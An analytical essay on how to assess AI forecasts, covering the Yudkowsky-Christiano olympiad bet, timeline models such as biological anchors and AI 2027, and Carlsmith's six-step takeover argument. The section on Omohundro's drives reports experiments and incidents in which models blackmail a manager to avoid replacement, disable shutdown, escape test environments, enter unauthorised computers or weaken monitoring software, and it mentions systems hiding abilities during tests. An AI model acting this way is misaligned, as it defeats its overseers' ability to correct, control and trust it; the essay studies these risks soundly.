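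Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear reactor. Each generation of a chain reaction multiplies the number of neutrons by some factor k. After 10,000 generations, k = 0.999 leaves about 0.00005 neutrons for every one at the start, while k = 1.001 gives about 22,000. A slight design improvement that moves k past 1 can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. If self-improving AI has a similar threshold, the years before AI reaches it could look quite ordinary.

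The mathematics is right, but the history supports Yudkowsky's argument less well. Before Enrico Fermi's team built the first working reactor, in Chicago in 1942, they measured neutrons in a long series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite. Those measurements let them estimate how many layers the full pile would need. Their theory predicted an end point and also gave them a number, k, to track on the way there. The chess prediction rests on thousands of earlier games. AI has no agreed equivalent of k, let alone a measured one.

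*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this kind of complaint about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. All three have a stake in the answer because they work at Mechanize, a company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. But an argument can be hard to test and still be true. If every view predicts the same events until shortly before the end, those events have a likelihood ratio of 1, and readers should keep the probabilities they had assigned from the reasoning alone. Yudkowsky also complained that critics are selective about when they demand testable predictions. He asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from the theories in Christiano's essay on gradual progress, which Yudkowsky thought couldn't even explain the known pace of human evolution. Scenarios that give dates, such as *AI 2027*, are easier to grade, but that alone doesn't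 make them more likely to be right.

### The bet on the mathematical olympiad

These debates did produce one bet, on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance. Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8%, close to the forecast that experts in the 2022 tournament later gave. Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records both forecasts and what he would conclude from each result.

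A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 16/8, or 2. No gold would favour Christiano by a ratio of 92/84, or about 1.1. A reader who initially trusted them equally would move to 67% for Yudkowsky after a gold medal, but only to 52% for Christiano without one. Christiano would have preferred a forecast nearer 50%, because he had so little to gain by being right.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that a language model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model sat two 4.5-hour exams under the same rules as human contestants, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reported the same score two days later. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had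 won their bet.

Christiano had said in advance that gold might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. He had also said that the result would provide little evidence about the nature of intelligence, and little about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete, because few people had yet invested much in machines that prove theorems.

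There are other reasons not to read much into this result. One commenter on Christiano's post thought most people in deep learning would have said more than 16%, and another gave 30% on intuition alone. So someone could have made the right forecast without sharing any of Yudkowsky's views on catastrophe. Both companies' systems also failed the sixth and hardest problem. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years, and had said that a gold medal without solving it would change his mind less.

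The method also surprised people. Commenters who knew the contest had expected specialised programs to earn many of the marks, for instance by turning geometry into algebra, but according to Wei, OpenAI had not used a narrow method designed for the task. Somebody who had bet on gold because geometry is easy to automate would have won for the wrong reason. When the bet was settled, one commenter could no longer remember which theories had produced the disagreement.

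### Omohundro's drives and misbehaving agents

Omohundro's 2008 paper offers a better test because it describes behaviour that might appear in fairly weak systems. In one example, a computer's only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would help it play better, and it can't play if someone switches it off or gives it another goal. So it has reasons to gather resources, stay on and protect its goal, although nobody programmed it to do so.

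Armstrong and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they think that claiming it very probably will requires several more assumptions. Plenty of people have goals without trying to become more powerful or more rational. The theorem behind expected utility shows that an agent that breaks the theorem's rules can be exploited, but not that anyone will exploit it badly enough to make it change. Such an agent might even avoid becoming a strict maximiser so as not to lose values it cares about. And the drives are dangerous only if the system will sacrifice nearly everything else to them, which is most plausible for systems with very simple goals. Even if the strong claim is wrong, they consider the model useful as a simple picture, like supply and demand curves, that designers can refer to when explaining why their own system differs.

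Evidence began to arrive in 2025. Anthropic let language models handle a fictional company's email. When the models discovered that a manager planned to replace them, some tried to blackmail the manager. Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned that the computer was about to shut down, and some disabled the shutdown. In 2026 AI companies also reported incidents that nobody had staged, in which agents escaped test environments, entered computers they had no permission to use, or weakened the software monitoring them.

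All this fits Omohundro's claim, but it has other explanations. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, so they may be imitating those. Or developers may have rewarded agents so heavily for finishing tasks that they treat a safety measure as one more obstacle, which people call over-persistence. The table shows where the explanations differ:

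| Test | Planning of the kind Omohundro describes | Imitation | Over-persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A shutdown would interrupt the task | Resists | Resists if the scene resembles a story | Resists |
| The task is finished and a shutdown follows | Resists if it has longer-term goals | May still resist | Accepts it |
| Developers plan to change its goals, with no task under way | Resists | Resists if the scene resembles a story | Accepts it |
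| The setting is dull and unlike any fiction | Resists | Mostly accepts it | Resists if a task is unfinished |

Most of the published cases belong in the first row, where all three explanations can predict the same behaviour. Palisade's models usually sabotaged the shutdown less often when the instructions told them to allow it, though some still resisted. This suggests that confusion or over-persistence explains part of the behaviour. But over-persistence partly fits Omohundro's argument too, since an agent that disables a monitor because it is in the way of its task is doing what he predicted, even if it does so from learned habit rather than reasoning. The important question is whether the behaviour will spread to new goals and situations, as planning would and a narrow habit might not.

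Suppose a reader in 2020 considered three views equally likely: that goals generally lead to such drives, that training would produce bad habits that look similar, and that AI assistants would do as they were told. If the reports of 2025 and 2026 had probabilities of 80%, 60% and 5% under these views, the reader's probabilities for the views should now be about 55%, 41% and 3%. The evidence nearly rules out the third view but barely helps the reader choose between the first two. Even these shifts may be too large, because experimenters were looking for bad behaviour and could adjust their scenarios until they found it. Companies' incident reports also rarely include the number of other runs that went normally.

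A lack of warning signs would be weak evidence too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can prove that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one. (This is Peter Barnett, not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, and both authors worked at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded.) In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them after several. A system might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. And a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as its supposed warning sign, for example if one technical advance produced both.

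If a test would catch a dangerous system 30% of the time and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7. It would lower a 20% estimate that the system is dangerous only to 15%, which is still some reassurance. People who say a clean result means nothing can't also treat a bad result as strong support for their view, unless they think safe systems would very rarely produce one.

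### How proxies fail in climate science

Climate scientists have a more formal way to learn about the distant future from something they can measure today. Their models disagree about how much the world will warm. If the models that show more of some present-day quantity also predict more of some future change, scientists can measure the present quantity in the real world and use the relationship to narrow the forecast. They call this an emergent constraint. In its simplest form they fit a line across the models,

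future change = a + b × present-day quantity

and then put the real measurement into it.

The standard example of a successful near-term test comes from Alex Hall and Xin Qu's 2006 paper, *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback in future climate change*. Snow reflects sunlight. When it melts, the darker ground absorbs more heat, which melts more snow. Climate models differed by a factor of three in the strength of this effect over the coming century. The effect also occurs every spring, and Hall and Qu found that models with a stronger effect in spring also had a stronger effect in the long run, with an almost perfect correlation. Satellites can measure the real spring effect, and most of the models fell outside the measured range.

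Thackeray, Hall and colleagues found in 2021 that the relationship was just as strong in the newest generation of models. It probably works because spring melting is a small version of the process that scientists want to predict. Even so, the newer models' predictions about snow differed almost as much as the older models' had, because identifying a model's error doesn't correct it.

Constraints on total warming have done much worse. In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5: do they hold for CMIP6?* (2020), Manuel Schlund and colleagues tested 11 published constraints on how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Most came from the previous generation of climate models, so the new generation was a fair test. Nearly all the relationships weakened, many of them substantially, and their warming ranges were 51% wider on average.

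Some of the original relationships may have been luck. With 20 models, two unrelated quantities will correlate more strongly than 0.6 about once in 200 tries, so a scientist who looks through 1,000 candidates should expect about five such correlations by chance. But Schlund and colleagues think the main reason is that the newer models represent clouds differently. Several of them predicted much more warming, without a matching change in the present-day quantities that were supposed to be correlated with it.

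Forecasters of AI takeover are in a worse position than climate scientists, who have dozens of models that simulate both the present and the future and can at least see whether the two are related. No such models exist for AI, so people who use benchmark scores as a guide to takeover are guessing both the measurement and its relationship to takeover. Doctors who suppressed extra heartbeats in heart patients relied on a similar proxy, chosen because it was easy to measure.

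The snow example suggests testing small versions of the process itself, such as whether people can correct an agent that has a reason to resist, in a setting where little is at stake. Those tests are much closer to the question than a mathematics score is. But they could fail as the cloud constraints did, if newer systems learn to recognise a test and behave well in it. The results would then stay the same even though the behaviour they were supposed to predict had changed.

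## Two AI forecasts examined: timeline models and the takeover argument

Two forecasts about AI have enough published detail for a reader to apply all these methods to them. One is a series of models that estimate when AI will match or exceed people. The other is a six-step argument that AI systems may permanently take power from people.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how to build such an AI, so Cotra used evidence from biology, including the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train one, and then estimated when a company could afford it.

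The estimates range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations. The low figure estimates the work a brain does to learn what an adult knows, which Cotra put at about 10¹⁵ operations a second over the roughly one billion seconds a 30-year-old has lived. But a newborn's brain isn't blank, because evolution has already shaped it. The high figure therefore adds up the work of animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to figures in between, based on how much training a neural network with the brain's capacity would need.

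The other half of the model is what a company can afford:

affordable computation = spending × operations per dollar × savings from better algorithms

Cotra assumed, roughly, that operations per dollar double every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the requirement about as often. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years. Together these multiply affordable computation by 2^(0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5), or about 2.5, each year. If $1 billion bought the equivalent of 10²⁷ operations in 2025, then

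year = 2025 + log₁₀(operations needed / 10²⁷) / 0.39

| Operations needed | Basis | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | One human lifetime | Already affordable |
| 10³⁰ | Brain-sized network, short training tasks (round figure) | 2033 |
| 10³⁵ | Brain-sized network, longer training tasks (round figure) | 2045 |
| 10⁴¹ | Evolution | 2061 |

This simplified formula leaves out Cotra's limit on spending, which delays the later dates. The full model gave about an even chance of such an AI by 2050.

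With growth this fast, the date depends more on the growth rates than on the biology. A thousandfold error in the number of operations needed moves the date by less than eight years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. Using that rate in the formula moves the date for 10³⁵ operations from 2045 to 2036. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040.

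The lifetime figure has already proved wrong. By 2023 companies had trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and no new industrial revolution followed. The higher figures depend on the same assumption, that only enough computation is missing.

### From task length to a date

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, built a model that starts from METR's estimate of the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. In early 2025 that length was about 15 minutes. The model extends it until AI is a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming job at an AI company faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published alongside the model, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The group's median dates were somewhat later than 2027, which it considered the single most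 likely year, because the date could slip by decades but couldn't come much sooner.

The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In one version the task length doubles every 4.5 months. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The two main forecasters also disagreed about the length of task an AI must handle to count as a superhuman coder. One said six weeks of human work, and Eli Lifland said ten years. The table shows how long AI would take to reach each threshold, with a thousand-year threshold added for comparison.

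| Task length required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Shrinking doubling times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 103 months | 41 months |

The forecasters' disagreement changes the predicted date by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, and by eight months if it shrinks. In the shrinking case, even a requirement of a thousand years adds only four more months. The model then moves all these dates earlier, on the assumption that better AI speeds up AI research.

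### titotal's objections

The most thorough critique of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal. He pointed out that the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only 45 months. The task length therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

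titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fit the past about equally well. One gives an infinite task length by 2030, and the other gives a few months. Six curves that people could defend with plausible stories put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. With only 11 data points, the data can't choose between them, so the choice of curve has to come from an argument about causes.

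Running the model backwards also showed that its formula for the research speed-up implied AI progress was already 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3% to 30%. A graph that the group had shared to illustrate its forecast did not come from the model.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points. The research speed-up had a bug, and fixing it moved the median nine months later. All the corrections from titotal and another critic, plus a few of the group's own, moved one of Lifland's medians from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid both critics $500. It also pointed to an error in the other direction in an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Correcting that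 error would move the median from around 2040 to around 2030.

But the group stood by the accelerating curve and said it should have given the curve more weight. If AI becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its task length has no limit. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth would have to accelerate at some point. The group also argues that someone who can manage a thousand-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-thousand-year one.

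This is a reasonable argument that growth will accelerate eventually, but it doesn't show that the acceleration had begun at 15 minutes or that 10% is the right figure. titotal doubts that longer tasks get easier for language models, because the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

The group agreed that many curves fit the data, but replied that people can't avoid making some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about how long lawyers will be in demand. This is a good reason to have a model, but it gives less support to one whose median moves by more than two years when someone checks the code.

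### Grading the scenario

The overall grade that Lifland and Kokotajlo gave *AI 2027* for 2025, about 65% of the predicted pace, hides a mixed set of results.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

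The grade also depends on how it is calculated. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. METR's task length was growing at 104% of the pace of a typical model run that reaches the scenario's dates, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the mistaken graph. People who had seen only the graph would have concluded that the forecast was failing on its central measure.

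At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so they shifted the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. But this calculation assumes that if benchmark scores are delayed, everything after them will be delayed in the same proportion, and the 2025 predictions can't test that.

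The group has revised its forecasts in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a rebuilt model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the assumed research speed-up was smaller. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

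By August 2026 the group gave most weight to a simpler measure, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that the gain (the factor minus 1) doubles every five months, and that a factor of 20 would mean full automation. Going from a factor of 2 to 20 would then take log₂(19 / 1) × 5, or about 21 months. But nobody knew the current factor. Anthropic's employees had estimated it at 4 on average, which would shorten the time to 13 months. An experiment by METR had found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low. Starting from 1.2, full automation would take 33 months.

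### The November 2026 estimate

A much bigger change followed in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data.

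Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining points on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when every developer's models were included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

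Few outsiders can check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say what kind of evidence was missing, but readers have to judge the estimate mainly by METR's competence and independence.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A doubling, with 80% of it due to AI, gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation with the figure for all developers gives 1.3. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a factor as high as 1.7.

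All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. At that point a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

To get a new date from the old model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures is February 2027. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and only its inputs were uncertain. But the surprise is also evidence against the model. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in its structure and thinks a better model would have given the result a 20% chance. The reader's confidence should now be

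(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 44%

They looked for the reason their model had missed and reached no firm conclusion.

They also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The extrapolations use METR's estimate, Anthropic employees' opinions about their own productivity, or Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI can do. If something unusual about Anthropic distorted all three sources, the extrapolations would go wrong together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

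Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely accepted METR's findings but came to think people were reading too much into them. One objection is that companies may have sped up by giving researchers more computing power for experiments, in which case AI accounts for less of the speedup. The other is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while people who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, from AI that is superb at AI research to AI that is superb at everything. That step may require data about other kinds of work that no amount of AI research can supply.

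The second objection is stronger, because METR's figures have almost no bearing on it. The figures are good evidence that AI research is speeding up, and they make a superhuman AI researcher in the next few years much more believable. But a forecast of when AI will exceed people at everything needs a separate argument.

### Effort and insight

Each of these models assumes that resources produce progress at some rate. Armstrong and colleagues warned in 2014 that this assumption works only for some kinds of achievement. They distinguished "grind", where people can be confident that enough hard work will succeed, from insight, which requires an unexpected idea. Managers can often predict how long grind will take, at least on other people's projects. Moore's law is the extreme case of predictable grind, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a steady trend. Armstrong and colleagues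 argued that if building human-level AI depends more on insight, like proving the Riemann hypothesis, forecasts of its date need much wider margins.

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. This supports models like Cotra's, because a company used computation to find an idea that mathematicians had failed to find in more than 160 years. Someone who said in 2020 that no amount of computing power could replace mathematical insight was wrong.

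This result doesn't show that forecasters can now predict insight. A year earlier, the expert panel's median forecast for a result like this by 2027 was 10%. Computation turned out to be enough, but nobody had a curve showing how much this problem would need.

Mathematics also suits AI better than many other fields do because a computer can check every step of a proof, so an AI can try a vast number of ideas and find out which ones work. AI research is partly like this, because researchers can measure whether a training method improves a test score, though large experiments are slow and expensive. Running a company or winning a war gives far fewer chances to test an idea and try again if it fails. The proof is therefore better evidence about automating AI research than about the wider abilities in Tadepalli's objection.

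### Carlsmith's six steps

Timeline models estimate when powerful AI will arrive, but they don't explain why it might be dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, offered an explanation in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at important tasks, make and follow plans, and understand what power over people and machines would let them do. Like Omohundro's chess computer, such a system may seek power even if nobody intended it to.

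Carlsmith split the takeover argument into six steps, all of which had to happen by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
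| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each step. The first two steps look more likely now than they did in 2021, because companies already sell AI agents and compete hard to improve them. But even if both were certain, his original figures for the other four steps would give a total of only 9.9%, and any argument for a much higher or lower total has to address whether people can control these systems.

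The forecasts for the first step and for control may also be linked. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, researchers have far less time to solve the problem in the third step than Carlsmith assumed.

### Too many steps, or too few

Critics on the pessimistic side think that splitting an argument into many steps makes the final probability too low, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. A 50% chance at each gave about 2%, and Trump won the nomination the following year. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the calculation used 50% for every stage, when the chance should rise as the candidate advances. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than people thought, and so more likely to survive the next.

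The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Imagine that control over AI is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy. If it is very hard, each of Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth steps has an 80% chance. If it is fairly easy, each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who considers each step separately will answer 45% every time and get a product of 9%. The true figure is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 26%

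The correct answers, each assuming the previous steps came true, are 45%, 72% and 79%. Carlsmith asked for probabilities of this kind, so the method is valid. But people may be unable to fully imagine a world in which the early steps have happened, so they may not raise their later answers enough. People are also reluctant to answer 95%, and several cautious answers of 80% multiply to a small number. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five figures raises the final probability from 5% to 12%.

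Splitting an outcome into steps tends to make it look unlikely, whether the outcome is good or bad. Someone could list five things that must go right for humanity to keep control, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that survival has a 33% chance. Forecasters can check for this problem by estimating the overall probability directly and comparing it with the product of the steps. When 42 people with an interest in AI risk gave figures for a version of Carlsmith's steps in 2022, their overall estimates were close to their products. That is mildly reassuring, though some of them may have multiplied the steps first.

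The opposite worry is that Carlsmith left out steps. A takeover might also require that governments fail to respond after the first trillion dollars of damage, or that no war stops AI development. Adding a condition with a 50% chance given all the others would halve the total, while adding one that is almost certain given the others would barely change it. The fifth step already covers much of the government response.

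The six steps cover only one way of losing power, in which AI systems first do enormous visible damage. Counting other routes would raise the total. An AI could behave well until it was strong enough to act, or people could gradually hand over control without any disaster. Anyone defending 5% as the total risk from AI would have to show that these routes add little.

### When the inputs are uncertain

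Carlsmith gives a single probability for each step, though hardly anyone is sure that a step has a 40% chance and not 20% or 60%. One way to include this uncertainty is to pick one survey answer at random for each step, multiply the answers, and repeat this thousands of times. This borrows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used to explain why nobody has detected aliens.

Multiplying the 42 people's average answers had given a risk of 18.7%. When the method was applied to their answers in 5,000 random draws, about half the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. The geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that gives small numbers more influence, was equivalent to a risk of 1.6%.

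The low results appear because a low estimate can reduce a product more than a high one can raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. If each of six steps is equally likely to have a true probability of 30% or 90%, the typical product, with three of each, is 2%.

But the average of all the products is still 4.7%, the same as using 60% for every step. If the inputs vary independently, the average of the products always equals the product of the averages. That average is the relevant figure for deciding how much to spend on a precaution, just as someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 2% or practically zero should act on 1%. The uncertainty is therefore no reason to replace 18.7% with 1.6%.

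Forecasters have a reasonable case for using geometric means to combine different people's forecasts, but the 5,000 products aren't people's forecasts. Each can mix answers from six people who disagree about how AI works. Someone who thinks control is hard will tend to give high probabilities for several steps, and mixing answers from different people destroys that pattern.

The exercise is more useful for deciding what to study. Whether people could stop a misbehaving AI from taking over was one of the survey steps that best separated high-risk results from low-risk ones. Self-described experts also differed most from other respondents on this step. They put the chance that people would fail at about 75%, compared with 50% among the others.

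### Both forecasts against each method

| Method | Timeline models | Takeover argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal support | Fair: computing power and research speed-ups clearly drive progress, but the step to all-round ability is uncertain | Mixed: strong for the incentives, partial for unintended power-seeking, weak for permanent loss of power |
| Argument error | Weak: corrections moved one median by over two years, and a later version gave under 4% to METR's result | Weak: missing steps or routes could change the total severalfold |
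| Coherence | Passes, because the dates come from simulated futures | Passes, because the steps multiply correctly |
| Expert agreement | Weak: around 2027 for some, 2050 for the expert panel, 2047 or 2116 for surveyed researchers | Very weak: reviewers of Carlsmith's report ranged from under one in a million to over 75% |
| Analogues | Fair for trends such as Moore's law, weak for brains and evolution | Weak: gorillas did not design or test people |
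| Near-term tests | Good for benchmarks and research speed, none yet for all-round ability | Some for power-seeking, none for permanent loss of power |

Both forecasts pass the coherence test, but those entries are the least informative in the table. The timeline model was as coherent with the bug as it was after the correction, and the figures for Carlsmith's six steps could be multiplied correctly even if every one of them were wrong.

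Experts disagree about the two forecasts for different reasons. Their dates differ partly because they define the target differently, since a superhuman AI researcher is an easier target than machines that can do every job. Carlsmith's reviewers all assessed the same six steps, so their disagreement is mostly about the world rather than definitions. Their estimates also vary too widely for an average to help, so a reader has to find out which step they disagree about and what evidence each of them has.

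Both forecasts are seriously vulnerable to errors in their arguments, but people can find those errors in timeline models. titotal could run the code, and METR's estimate showed within three months that a prediction was wrong. Sarma and colleagues still count the lack of independent validation among the field's main gaps. That gap matters more now that a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 depends largely on evidence that one company has withheld. They suggest that planners decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. That would at least stop people from explaining away a surprise.

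Researchers have no such check on the fifth step of the takeover argument, because they can't let an AI do a trillion dollars of damage to see whether people regain control. They can test whether agents seek power in small, contained settings, but that bears on the third and fourth steps. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step is almost entirely judgement, and halving it would halve the final estimate.
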